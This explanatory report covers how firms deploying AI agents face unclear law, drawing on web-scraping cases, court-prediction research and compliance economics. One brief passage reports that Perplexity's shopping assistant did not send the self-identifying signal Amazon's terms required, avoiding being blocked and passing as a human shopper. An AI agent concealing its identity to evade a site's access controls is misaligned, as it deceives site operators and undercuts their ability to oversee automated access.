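# AI compliance duties when legal outcomes are hard to predict

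## When the law gives no clear answer in advance

A person or company normally complies with the law by finding out what it requires and then doing it. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) often cannot find this out, because nobody can say with confidence beforehand whether a court would find an act lawful. They must still decide whether to act. Lawyers, economists and philosophers worked on this problem long before AI, and their answers bear on what a duty to comply can demand while its content is in doubt, including how sure an actor must be and whom it should ask.

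Suppose a market research firm wants a daily record of prices and customer reviews from a large retailer's website. It gives the job to an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The firm is the agent's deployer, the organization that uses it, and another company, the developer, built it. Some of the website's pages are public and others require a customer login, but its terms of service forbid automated collection ("scraping") on all of them. Is the collection illegal?

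Competent lawyers disagree about web scraping, and each side can cite recent decisions by United States courts. In January 2024 a federal judge ruled that Meta's terms applied only to logged-in users, and so not to Bright Data, which collected public pages without an account, according to Terms.Law's *From API Terms to Courtroom* (2025). In an earlier case, an appeals court thought that hiQ probably did not break federal anti-hacking law by collecting public LinkedIn profiles, although the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. On the other side, a federal judge ruled in March 2026 that copyright law did not block Reddit's claims against the AI developer Anthropic for breach of contract, trespass and unfair competition over scraped posts, as Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026) reports. She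 sent the case to a state court without deciding whether Reddit was right.

Legal outcomes are hard to predict partly because "illegal" can mean a crime, a civil wrong such as trespass, or a breach of contract. One night's data collection might be any of these or none.

### Where the doubt comes from

Some of the uncertainty comes from the wording of the law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, dates from 1984 and punishes whoever intentionally "accesses" a protected computer without authorization. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026), three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had to decide what "accesses" means for Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser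 and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Amazon argued that Perplexity was therefore directing an autonomous shopper on Amazon's computers. Perplexity compared the assistant to an ordinary browser that fills in the user's address at checkout. A reasonable reader could accept either account of "access". The judges concluded that the user had probably accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool.

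Precedents conflict as well. Federal copyright law overrides ("preempts") state-law claims that merely repeat a copyright claim under another name. If it overrides the retailer's contract claim, the terms of service lose much of their force against the firm. In May 2024 a federal court in northern California held that copyright law overrode claims by X Corp., formerly Twitter, against Bright Data. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024) notes that the appeals courts had already split over whether a contract term is enough to save such a claim. In the Reddit case, another judge of the same court found an "extra element" in each of Reddit's claims and held that copyright law overrode none of them. One trial judge's decision does not bind the others, so a lawyer advising the firm can only report that judges have ruled both ways.

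New technology adds doubt even where older cases are settled. The Ninth Circuit judges found almost no case law on who is responsible for the acts of an AI agent, and the two closest precedents were poor matches. In a 2016 case, Power Ventures lost after it kept sending messages through Facebook despite being told to stop, but the judges simply assumed that Power "accessed" Facebook's computers. In a 2022 case, the judge declined to impose liability for a browser extension that passively copied data Facebook had already sent to its users. Perplexity's assistant appears to do more than copy passively. The Ninth Circuit judges stressed that they were ruling only on the technology described in the filings, not creating a general regime for AI agents. Their decision may not even help the market research firm in the opening case, because it protects a developer by treating the user as the one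 who enters the website, and the firm is the user.

Disputed facts also make legal outcomes hard to predict. Amazon and Perplexity disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the signal that identifies its software after Amazon blocked it. The research firm would face a different dispute, over whether its agent's visits harm the retailer, and the answer could decide the case. Authors Alliance's *Anticircumvention Law is Not the Right Solution to Webscraping* (2026) recounts that a federal judge threw out X Corp.'s contract and trespass claims against Bright Data because X could not show actual damage. The firm cannot see the retailer's servers, so it cannot determine before it acts whether its agent's visits do harm.

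Finally, judges can disagree about the same case. The trial judge in the Amazon case said it was close, then ordered Perplexity's agent off Amazon customers' accounts on 9 March 2026. The appeals judges lifted that order on 4 August, and in September the appeals court turned down a further request from Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). A lawyer who answered the firm's question in April would have had good reason to change that answer in September.

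Disagreement between judges is easy to overstate. Southern's *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal court dismissed Google's claims that SerpApi, a scraping company, had unlawfully bypassed the technical barriers protecting its search results. Less than two weeks later, a New York judge let most of Reddit's similar claims against SerpApi go ahead, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). Shopifreaks' *Reddit's DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026) reports the New York judge's explanation that Reddit had identified specific prohibited uses in its licensing deal with Google, whereas Google had only asserted that it held licences in general. At least some of the difference between the rulings therefore comes from what each company put in its complaint. Schwartz's *Google Loses Another Round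 in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026) reports that Google lost again in November, with 21 days to amend.

Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, defines legal uncertainty as doubt about the content of the law, factual uncertainty as doubt about the state of the world, and law-fact uncertainty as doubt about how a judge, jury or agency will apply the law to the facts. He does not claim that the boundaries are sharp. By these definitions, the preemption split is legal uncertainty, and the effect of the agent's visits on the retailer is factual uncertainty. The dispute over "access" in the Amazon case is mostly law-fact uncertainty, because the Supreme Court had already defined the word as entering a computer system or part of one, and the open question was whether relaying screenshots and instructions amounts to entering.

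He does claim that people worry too much about the content of the law, because doubt about the facts and about how the law applies to them is so widespread that perfectly clear law would still leave people unsure of the outcome. One of his reasons is that someone deciding how to act often does not know which state, court or judge will hear a later dispute. This fits the opening case well, since the retailer would have some choice over where to sue. His emphasis on facts fits less well, since an agent can log every page it visits and the parties may agree about nearly everything that happened.

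Legal uncertainty, in the sense that matters for compliance, includes doubt about what the law says and doubt about how it applies. For someone who must decide now, the two have much the same effect, because in either case nobody knows how a court would treat the conduct, even if everyone accepts the facts. Raskolnikov's *Probabilistic Compliance* (2017) takes this practical view. Where the law is unclear, it treats compliance as a matter of degree, measured by the probability that the relevant authority will accept one's position as lawful.

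### Legal uncertainty and detection uncertainty

Uncertainty about whether anyone will notice and pursue a violation is different from uncertainty about the law, although the calculation can be the same. Suppose the firm's agent uses a stolen password to get in, which is plainly illegal, and causes $10,000 of harm. The retailer discovers one such intrusion in four and always recovers its loss when it does. The firm's expected payment is 0.25 × $10,000, or $2,500, and the only uncertainty is whether the retailer will detect the intrusion.

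Now suppose the agent collects only public pages and identifies itself on every visit, and the retailer is certain to sue. There is a 25 per cent chance that a court would find the collection unlawful, in which case it would award the same $10,000. The expected payment is again $2,500, but here the only uncertainty is whether the collection is lawful.

A standard remedy for imperfect detection is to multiply damages by one over the chance of discovery. For the stolen password, the multiplier is four, which brings the expected payment back up to the $10,000 of harm. Raskolnikov argues, against the prevailing view, that such a multiplier suits uncertainty about detection but not uncertainty about the law. The example suggests a reason. The three out of four intrusions that went undiscovered were wrongs for which nobody paid. But when a court would rule for the firm three times out of four,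 those rulings are findings that it did nothing wrong, so a fourfold award in the remaining case would charge the firm, on average, as though it had broken the law every time.

Real disputes combine uncertainty about what the law allows with uncertainty about whether anyone will bring a challenge. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026), Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, and Perplexity chose not to send the identifying signal, which would have let Amazon block its assistant. An agent that passes for a human shopper is less likely to be challenged, but that doesn't change whether its access is legal.

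### Rules and standards

How much legal uncertainty a person faces depends partly on whether the law is a rule or a standard. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour or the requirement that a US president be at least thirty-five. A judge or other official settles the content of a standard afterwards, looking at all the circumstances, as with a duty to drive at a "reasonable speed". Words such as "reasonable", "substantial" and "material" usually signal a standard.

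Muchmore treats fixed rules and open-ended standards as ends of a continuum, and wording alone does not determine where a law sits on it. The First Amendment reads like a flat prohibition ("Congress shall make no law"), yet courts generally apply it by weighing free speech against other interests. Officials can also move a law along the continuum. Raskolnikov's example is a punitive US tax regime for companies that shift their legal home abroad, which spares those with "substantial business activities" in the new country. The tax authorities needed ten years and three attempts to interpret that phrase. They tried two versions of a multi-factor test before settling on a fixed threshold of 25 per cent of the group's employees, pay, assets and income.

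Rules do not always remove doubt, however. Muchmore observes that when two rules point to opposite outcomes and no accepted higher rule selects between them, it becomes hard to know in advance which one will govern, and the pair starts to work like a standard. The research firm is in roughly that position on preemption. The only really rule-like text it has is the website's own ban on automated collection, and the dispute is over whether that ban has legal force.

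### Duties as forecasts

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the best-known account of law for people in this position. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), he defined the law as prophecies of what the courts will do. On this view, saying that the firm has a legal duty to leave the retailer's website alone means predicting that a court will make it pay if it does not. The firm's question becomes an empirical one, answered with a percentage, and the answer's usefulness depends on how accurately anyone can forecast court decisions. Many commercial lawyers already talk this way when they put odds on a client's position.

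The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the main objection to treating legal rules as forecasts of court rulings in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A judge who asks what the law requires is looking for reasons to rule one way or the other, not forecasting her own ruling. People outside the courts also treat legal rules as reasons for action and as grounds for criticising others, which a forecast would not be. Hart added that a man can have a duty to report for military service even if he has bribed the police and faces no prospect of punishment.

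A defender of Holmes can answer the bribery example by asking only what a court would do if the case reached it, which sets aside uncertainty about detection. The point about the judge is harder to answer. It seems most sensible to treat a forecast as evidence of what the duty is, and for a firm outside the courtroom it may be the best evidence available. A 30 per cent chance of losing would then be evidence about whether the firm has a duty, and would not mean that it has 30 per cent of one.

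### Hard questions and questions without an answer

A forecast of 50 per cent can mean that a legal question is hard or that it is indeterminate. A question is hard when the law contains an answer that takes skill or labour to find, and indeterminate when the statutes, precedents and accepted methods of argument do not settle it and a court has to choose. Philosophers dispute how often questions are indeterminate, if they ever are. Ronald Dworkin held that even hard cases have a single right answer, although only an idealised judge, whom he called Hercules, could be sure of reaching it. Anthony D'Amato denied that any case has a single right answer but accepted that lawyers can predict how judges will probably decide. Hart thought that indeterminacy was real but marginal, a result of the open texture of language. Muchmore, who surveys the dispute, points out that a practical person need not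 resolve it, since all sides can accept that some legal requirements produce more predictable results than others.

Whether the question is hard or indeterminate still affects what the firm should do next. Paying for more legal research may well answer a hard question. If the question is indeterminate, research can only help the firm predict a choice that no court has yet made, so the firm would probably do better to ask the retailer for permission or change the plan.

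Under the rule of lenity, courts read a truly ambiguous criminal statute against liability. The Ninth Circuit judges gave this as a further reason for siding with Perplexity. Lenity will not protect the firm from a breach of contract claim, and the judges noted that Amazon remained free to regulate access through its terms of service.

### Who has to decide

Compliance duties currently fall on people and companies. The Ninth Circuit read "whoever" in the CFAA as meaning a person, and held that the assistant, "however advanced", is a tool. Responsibility therefore falls on the developer or the deployer, but the line between them is unclear. McCarthy (2026) welcomed the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. In comments on the same page, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that a developer who does too much for its users may cross an "undefined and currently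 invisible line" and become the responsible party. He also asked whether Amazon could now pursue the users instead. An AI system might arguably have duties of its own, and Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors have proposed "law-following AI", agents designed to refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means.

The rule "obey the law" does not settle what the firm, the developer or the agent should do about the retailer's website. The firm is willing to obey, but its own lawyer might be only 60 per cent sure whether the collection is lawful. The developer has to set a policy for all its customers before it has seen any particular job. If its agents refuse whenever a website's terms prohibit a job, they treat every website owner's wishes as law, including wishes that courts have declined to enforce. If they ignore the terms, some of them will break contracts that do bind logged-in users. The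 agent has the firm's instruction, the text of the terms and perhaps a good knowledge of the cases, but no ruling on the act it is about to perform. All three need to know how probable it must be that the collection is lawful before they go ahead, and what to do when the probability is lower than that. US tax practice does attach such a figure to doubtful positions.

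## How well court decisions can be predicted

Requiring conduct to have a certain probability of being lawful is useful only if someone can estimate that probability. Lawyers do this informally when they advise clients. Researchers do it systematically, which they call judgment prediction, and have tested how well statistical models, language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text, such as those behind ChatGPT) and people predict real rulings.

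### Forecasting the highest courts

Much of the early work was on the US Supreme Court, which publishes how each justice voted. Forecasters usually try to predict whether the Court will affirm or reverse the decision under review. In the term that began in October 2002, a simple statistical model built by Theodore Ruger and colleagues correctly predicted 75 per cent of outcomes, compared with 59 per cent for a group of legal experts. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz 2026) reports that a 2017 model by Daniel Katz and colleagues correctly predicted 70 per cent of case outcomes and 72 per cent of individual votes.

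These scores look weaker when compared with always predicting a win for the party that asked the Court to hear the case. The Court mostly picks its own cases, and that party has historically won 66 per cent of the time or more, according to Adam Feldman, who writes about Supreme Court statistics. This simple rule would come within a few points of Katz's model.

Stiglitz trained a newer kind of model on fifteen years of Supreme Court decisions, filings and oral arguments, and tested it on the term that began in October 2024. It correctly predicted 82 per cent of case outcomes and 74 per cent of votes, while the leading collection of human predictions got 76 per cent of outcomes and 80 per cent of votes right. Forecasters can predict more votes but fewer outcomes correctly because, when the justices split five to four, one wrong vote is enough to get the outcome wrong. The Court decides only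 about sixty cases a term, so the model's lead on outcomes amounts to about four cases, and Stiglitz urges some caution about it. He also found that oral argument improved the predictions substantially, but a company deciding whether to scrape a website has no oral argument or briefs to draw on.

General-purpose language models seem to have more trouble. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the following term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but much of their success with individual votes came from the justices' usual ideological alignment rather than anything specific to the case. They also predicted too many ideological splits, particularly in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds. This matters for compliance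 because the scraping disputes depend on technical points such as what "accesses" means.

### Scores that flatter the forecaster

Researchers also tried early on to predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have violated people's rights. Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues reported in 2016 that their model predicted about 79 per cent of outcomes correctly, where guessing would score 50 per cent. But the model was given the court's own published judgments, with the verdict removed. Judges write up the facts when they already know how they will rule, and their phrasing can give the result away. Performance dropped when Masha Medvedeva and colleagues instead used documents written before the judgment, according to *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026). The earlier documents can also leave out facts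 that mattered to the ruling, which may explain part of the drop.

Watson and colleagues used 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal to measure how well outcomes can be predicted. Each model predicted a win, a loss or some other outcome from a short summary of the facts and a description of the claim. The team scored the predictions with macro-F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses, gives each outcome equal weight and has a maximum of 1. The best models reached 0.62. DeepSeek, a language model, scored 0.47 without examples and 0.54 with five examples. Law PhD students who specialised in employment law scored about 0.51 from the same summaries.

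The team then identified 200 three-word phrases that hinted at the result, such as "claimant failed to". A model given only these phrases scored 0.56, better than the PhD students. Retraining the full model without them lowered its score only slightly, from 0.623 to 0.616, which Watson and colleagues take as a sign that the texts also contain real predictive information. That reading may be a little generous, because some giveaways probably remained. The summaries still came from finished judgments, and a law professor and a PhD candidate who checked a sample of the phrases agreed only 73 per cent of the time on which ones gave away the result.

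A further problem is that language models may have read the ruling, or commentary on it, during training. It is hard to say how much this inflates scores. *Commit or Abstain* (2026) tested whether models can identify the right legal authority and found that the strongest models could often pick out what a case had decided from its citation alone. Yet hiding the names and citations lowered scores by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points. Memory could inflate scores more when models predict outcomes, because a model that remembers who won does not need to reason about the case. The cleanest test uses cases decided after the model's training ended.

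### Ordinary lawsuits

Supreme Court cases are unusual, and few companies will ever have one. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, studied 102,721 civil cases from federal and state courts in 12 US states. They used only documents filed before each case ended, and they trained their model on earlier cases and tested it on later ones. At every filing, the model estimated the probability that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. It relied most on how the most similar earlier cases had ended, much as a litigator would.

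The model's top choice was right for 61 per cent of filings, compared with 45 per cent for always predicting a settlement. The model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90 per cent in about one filing in twenty, and those forecasts were right 95 to 97 per cent of the time. When it put a plaintiff's chances in the middle of the range, it was right only about half the time.

Some kinds of case were much easier to predict than others. Tort cases, which concern civil wrongs such as negligence, were the most predictable, while intellectual property, property and business disputes were the least. Federal cases were harder to predict than state ones, and disputes involving companies were harder than those involving individuals. The market research firm's dispute with the retailer has nearly all the features of an unpredictable case, because two companies would be arguing, perhaps in federal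 court, partly about the reach of copyright law.

### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the forecaster picks the right outcome. Applying a legal threshold also requires calibration, which means that stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many positions a 75 per cent chance of success, about three-quarters of them succeed. Accuracy does not measure this. *Can LLMs Predict the Future* (2026) gives the example of two models that assign probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 to the same event. Both predict that the event will happen, but a client would act very differently on the two probabilities.

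A model's calibration can improve without a matching gain in accuracy. *Commit or Abstain* reports accuracy alongside expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Qwen3-8B, a small model, started with an accuracy of 43.6 per cent and a very poor calibration error of 0.504. Two different methods of further training each cut the error to about 0.025, but one raised accuracy to 64 per cent and the other to 75 per cent.

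The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Suppose two lawyers each estimate the probability that a court will find the data collection lawful in each of five disputes. The Brier score measures how accurate their estimates are. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

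| Dispute | Court's ruling | Cautious lawyer | Squared error | Bold lawyer | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lawful (1) | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | Lawful (1) | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | Unlawful (0) | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.9025 |
| 4 | Lawful (1) | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | Unlawful (0) | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| **Average** | | | **0.158** | | **0.1825** |

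Both lawyers picked the right side in four of the five disputes, so they are equally accurate. The bold lawyer has the worse Brier score because of dispute 3, where they told the client that the collection was almost certainly lawful. A third lawyer who knew only that courts approve 60 per cent of such collections, and forecast 60 per cent every time, would score 0.24. That lawyer would be perfectly calibrated but of little use, because the forecast would be the same for strong and weak positions. The cautious lawyer's score is about a third lower than this baseline.

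Lawyers appear to be poorly calibrated about their own cases. Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American lawyers to name a minimum goal for a case heading for trial and to say how confident they were of reaching it. The lawyers were overconfident overall, and those with more years of experience were no better calibrated. Lera and colleagues also cite evidence that parties who reject settlement offers often do worse at trial. The lawyers in the 2010 study were already committed to one side, so a neutral adviser might do better. A company that needs a probability before it acts therefore has reason to ask someone other than the lawyer who would argue the case.

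### How far judges differ

Real cases are never identical, so it is hard to tell from published rulings how much depends on the judge. Experiments avoid this problem by giving many judges the same file. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes one that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann ran with 61 US federal judges. A woman was badly injured in a car that her friend was driving, and the judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Kansas would have capped her damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, while Nebraska would have allowed the full $750,000.

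Some judges had to apply a Wyoming rule, which selects the law of the state where the accident happened. Others had to apply a South Dakota standard, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took that to be the state where both people lived. Overall, the judges reached the legally expected answer 52 per cent of the time.

When the plaintiff was the more sympathetic party and the accident happened in Nebraska, every judge followed the Wyoming rule. When it happened in Kansas, and the same rule therefore capped her damages, only a third did. Only about eight judges received each version of the case, so these percentages are rough. Still, many judges seem to have disliked the cap. Only 31 per cent of them applied it, although the law called for it in 46 per cent of the cases they received. The shortfall was about twice as large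 under the standard as under the rule. Posner and Saran accept that some of these "errors" may be legitimate, since a standard lets judges reach a result they think just. The judges also had only 50 minutes to work on the case.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 federal judges an appeal against a war crimes conviction. When the precedent in the file supported the conviction, all the judges upheld it for a defendant who had mocked the tribunal, but only 40 per cent did so for one who had expressed deep regret. Remorse after the event was not supposed to matter, although a judge could perhaps treat it as evidence about the defendant's state of mind. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a forecaster who studied only those reasons would not have learned that it mattered.

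### Language models as judges and jurors

Posner and Saran gave the same files to language models. In the car accident case, GPT-5 gave the legally expected answer in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro was equally consistent. In the war crimes case, an older model, GPT-4o, followed precedent and was unaffected by the defendant's remorse, much like the law students in a version of the same experiment. But Posner and Saran also cite work by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme in which some models changed their answers to identical legal questions as much as half the time.

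A model that applies the law consistently can still be bad at predicting judges. GPT-5's rulings would have predicted the 61 judges' decisions correctly about 52 per cent of the time, roughly as often as a coin toss. Posner and Saran also asked GPT-4o directly to predict how 25 federal judges would vote in the war crimes case. It predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold the conviction in every version, even though the real judges' votes varied widely. They suspect that models learn from legal texts the "official story" that judges simply apply the law. Such a model might do well at the job of Hart's judge, who looks for the correct answer, but badly at the prediction Holmes had in mind. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and newer ones might predict judges much better if asked to.

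Many legal questions depend on what a reasonable person would have done. In the United States, a jury of ordinary people often decides them, so a forecaster has to predict lay opinion. Christopher Jaeger found that people judging negligence care more about whether a precaution is common than whether it is worth its cost, although most scholars favour the cost test. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) repeated his study with language models as participants, using four accident scenarios. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that models give more weight to common practice, as people do. Other replications found many further similarities between models and people, but also differences that sometimes depended on the model.

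This is encouraging for forecasting, but predicting the average person's view of what is reasonable is not the same as predicting a particular jury's. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) notes that scholars have long argued that these views vary along demographic lines. O'Keefe and colleagues also report doubts about whether courts should hold AI systems to the human standard, because AI can outperform people at many tasks.

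### Why litigated cases are the hard ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from disputes that reached a court, which are not typical, as George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained in 1984. Suppose the retailer sues the market research firm for $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $15,000. If both sides think the retailer has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the retailer expects to gain $75,000 from a trial after costs, and the firm expects to lose $105,000. Both would prefer any settlement between those figures to a trial. Now suppose the retailer puts its chance at 70 per cent and the firm puts it at 30 per cent. The retailer expects to gain $55,000 from a trial and the firm expects to lose only $45,000, so no settlement satisfies both.

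In this example, the two sides go to trial when their estimates differ by more than 30 percentage points. A gap that large is unlikely when the law clearly favours one side, because both estimates will be near the same end of the scale. It is much more likely when the case is close. Priest and Klein therefore expected plaintiffs to win about half of the cases that go to trial, if both sides have equal stakes and predict equally well.

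Later studies found that this selection happens but that plaintiffs do not always win half the time. Win rates are also an indirect test, since a mix of certain winners and certain losers could produce a 50 per cent rate. Stiglitz instead used his model's forecasts and found that the probabilities of reversal clustered a little above 50 per cent, with few cases sure to lose. Lera and colleagues found that the ordinary civil cases that were hardest to predict lasted longest. About a third of the most uncertain filings came from cases that settled, compared with more than half of filings with low to intermediate uncertainty. They caution that part of this pattern follows from how they measure uncertainty.

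Clear legal questions, such as whether a stolen password counts as authorization, are unlikely to go to trial. Prediction scores from litigated cases therefore probably understate how predictable the law is for everyday compliance questions. The scores may be about right for web scraping, where companies are actively fighting over the answer.

### How much of the error could go away

Better information improves predictions more in clear cases than in hard ones. Lera and colleagues compared their full model with a simpler one that used only basic facts, such as the area of law and the type of parties. Among the clearest cases, when the two models disagreed, the full model was right 90 per cent of the time. Among the hardest, neither had a real advantage. Lera and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the remaining uncertainty comes from the law or from facts missing from the record, such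 as what the parties know privately. Their model also used extracted features and numerical representations of the documents rather than the wording itself, so a strong language model reading the full record might find more.

Some prediction error comes from variation in how judges decide. If two-thirds of judges would rule one way on the same file, a forecaster who does not know which judge will hear the case cannot expect to be right more than two-thirds of the time, or to get a Brier score better than about 0.22. Knowing the judge would help if judges differ in stable ways, but not if the same judge might rule differently on another day. The car accident experiment cannot separate these explanations because each judge decided only one version of the case. Lera and colleagues found that information about judges added little once they had accounted for similar earlier cases. Supreme Court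 forecasters have an advantage because the same nine justices normally hear every case.

A company that has not yet acted does not know which court would hear a dispute or what the other side would put in its complaint, and the SerpApi rulings suggest that the complaint can matter. Neither better models nor more consistent judges would remove this uncertainty. Better models will probably make it much easier to forecast the answers to clear and moderately difficult legal questions, but will help less where judges would disagree.

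### Whether forecasts would change the rulings

Accurate forecasts could affect the cases they predict if many people used them. Two parties who see the same reliable forecast have less to disagree about, so more cases should settle. That saves money, but Stiglitz worries about the cases that would disappear. A claim that is very likely to lose under current law sometimes persuades a court to change that law. Courts would also issue fewer rulings to train future models on, and the remaining cases would tend to be closer.

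Judges may see the forecasts too. Surveys suggest that a majority of federal judges already use AI tools in some capacity, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*. *The Economist* has also compared AI models' predictions of pending Supreme Court cases with the public's in the *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*, a contest hosted by Good Judgment Open. A judge who consults the same model as the parties might move towards its answer, making the model look more accurate than it was, though this is mostly speculation so far. Stiglitz points out that courts could limit forecasting, for instance by waiting longer to announce which judges will hear a case.

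Forecasts could also become true without any judge reading them. If thousands of companies see a model's forecast that they can probably skip some precaution, many will skip it. Jurors who judge reasonableness by common practice would then be more likely to excuse a company that skipped it.

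## How unclear law changes what firms do

A forecast gives a firm its chance of losing if it goes ahead as planned, but most firms can also change the plan. The market research firm could have its agent request fewer pages, which would make a court more likely to accept the collection. This caution costs money, so the firm has to decide how cautious to be, which depends partly on how unclear the law is.

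People disagree about whether unclear law makes firms more or less cautious. Some lawyers worry that it scares firms away from useful activities, and some regulators like it because they expect firms to be extra careful when they do not know exactly what is illegal. Others worry that a firm with a decent chance of winning in court has less reason to hold back. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, showed that both effects are real and that either can be stronger.

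### Overcompliance and undercompliance

Suppose the law lets a firm's AI agent put a "reasonable" load on other people's websites, but nobody knows how much load a court would consider reasonable. The agent collects data from a retailer's website, and x is the load it puts on the site, in units of 10,000 page requests a night. The data from each unit is worth $100 to the firm, so its benefit is B(x) = 100x dollars. The harm to the retailer is L(x) = 50x² dollars, which rises faster than the load because an extra request slows the website more when traffic is already heavy.

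The best load for society, x*, is the one at which the next request would cost the retailer as much as it earns the firm. At load x, an extra unit earns the firm B′(x) = 100 and costs the retailer L′(x) = 100x, so x* is 1, or 10,000 requests.

If everyone knew that the legal limit was 10,000 requests, the firm would make exactly that many, earn $100 and pay nothing. One more request would make the firm liable for all the harm its agent did, about $50, which is far more than a single request is worth.

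Now suppose the firm does not know the limit. Let F(x) be the probability that a court sets the limit below x, which is also the probability that the firm has to pay. Its expected profit is:

P(x) = B(x) − F(x)L(x)

A small increase in the load changes this profit at the rate:

P′(x) = B′(x) − F(x)L′(x) − F′(x)L(x)

At the best load B′(x*) equals L′(x*), and substituting one for the other gives Calfee and Craswell's result:

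P′(x*) = [1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*)

If this is positive, the firm profits by exceeding the best load, which is undercompliance. If it is negative, the firm profits by staying below that load, which is overcompliance.

The expression [1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) is the extra harm that the firm does not expect to pay for. L′(x*) is the extra harm from slightly more traffic, and 1 − F(x*) is the chance that the firm escapes liability. This term always pushes the firm towards too much risk, just as thieves have more incentive to steal when the police catch only some of them.

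The expression F′(x*)L(x*) is the cost of a weaker position in court. F′(x*) is how fast the chance of liability rises with the load, and L(x*) is the whole bill a liable firm pays. This cost pushes the firm towards too much care, because cutting the load a little lowers its chance of paying the entire bill, including the part for harm that even a careful firm would have caused.

Which incentive is stronger depends on how unclear the law is. Suppose the limit follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 10,000 requests, so that courts are as likely to be too lenient as too strict, and F(x*) is 0.5. If the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.2 (2,000 requests), the limit has about a two-in-three chance of falling between 8,000 and 12,000 requests.

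A firm handling 10,000 requests would earn $1 by adding 100 more. The extra requests would do about $1 of harm, of which the firm expects to pay half. They would also raise its chance of liability by about two percentage points, which on a $50 bill adds another $1 to what it expects to pay. The firm would lose 50 cents, so it is better off cutting its load. The formula gives the same answer per unit of 10,000 requests, 0.5 × 100 − 1.99 × 50, or about −50.

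With a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit could easily be anywhere between 5,000 and 15,000 requests. An extra 100 requests now raise the chance of liability by only 0.8 of a percentage point, which costs the firm 40 cents. The firm gains 10 cents overall, and the formula gives about +10. It would choose roughly 9,000 requests under moderately vague law (a standard deviation of 0.2), which is too careful, and roughly 10,500 under very vague law (0.5), which is slightly careless.

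### What tips the balance

Overcompliance is more likely when an activity does a lot of harm even at the best level of care, because the firm then has large damages to avoid. When that level of care removes nearly all the harm, the potential damages are small and undercompliance is more likely. Calfee and Craswell also found that overcompliance is quite likely even when courts are too strict as often as they are too lenient, which contradicts an earlier suggestion by the legal scholar Richard Posner that errors matter only when they are biased. Firms that dislike risk are more inclined to overcomply, since they will pay extra to avoid large, uncertain damages.

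Firms' incentives also depend on how courts calculate damages. The example uses full damages, under which a liable firm pays for all the harm it did. Courts sometimes charge only for the harm above what the law allowed, which Calfee and Craswell call incremental damages. A firm barely over the limit then owes almost nothing, so it has no reason to overcomply. Only the incentive to take too much risk remains, and in the example it is +50 however wide the spread.

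This explains why the standard multiplier, one over the chance of liability, often fails to produce the right level of compliance. At the best load, the firm's chance of liability is one half, so the multiplier would be two. Under incremental damages, doubling works because half of a double payment equals the harm. Under full damages, doubling makes the existing overcompliance worse. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it would push the firm's load down from 9,000 requests to about 8,000. The right multiplier in that case is about 0.67, so the court should charge less than the harm. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the right multiplier is about 1.1.

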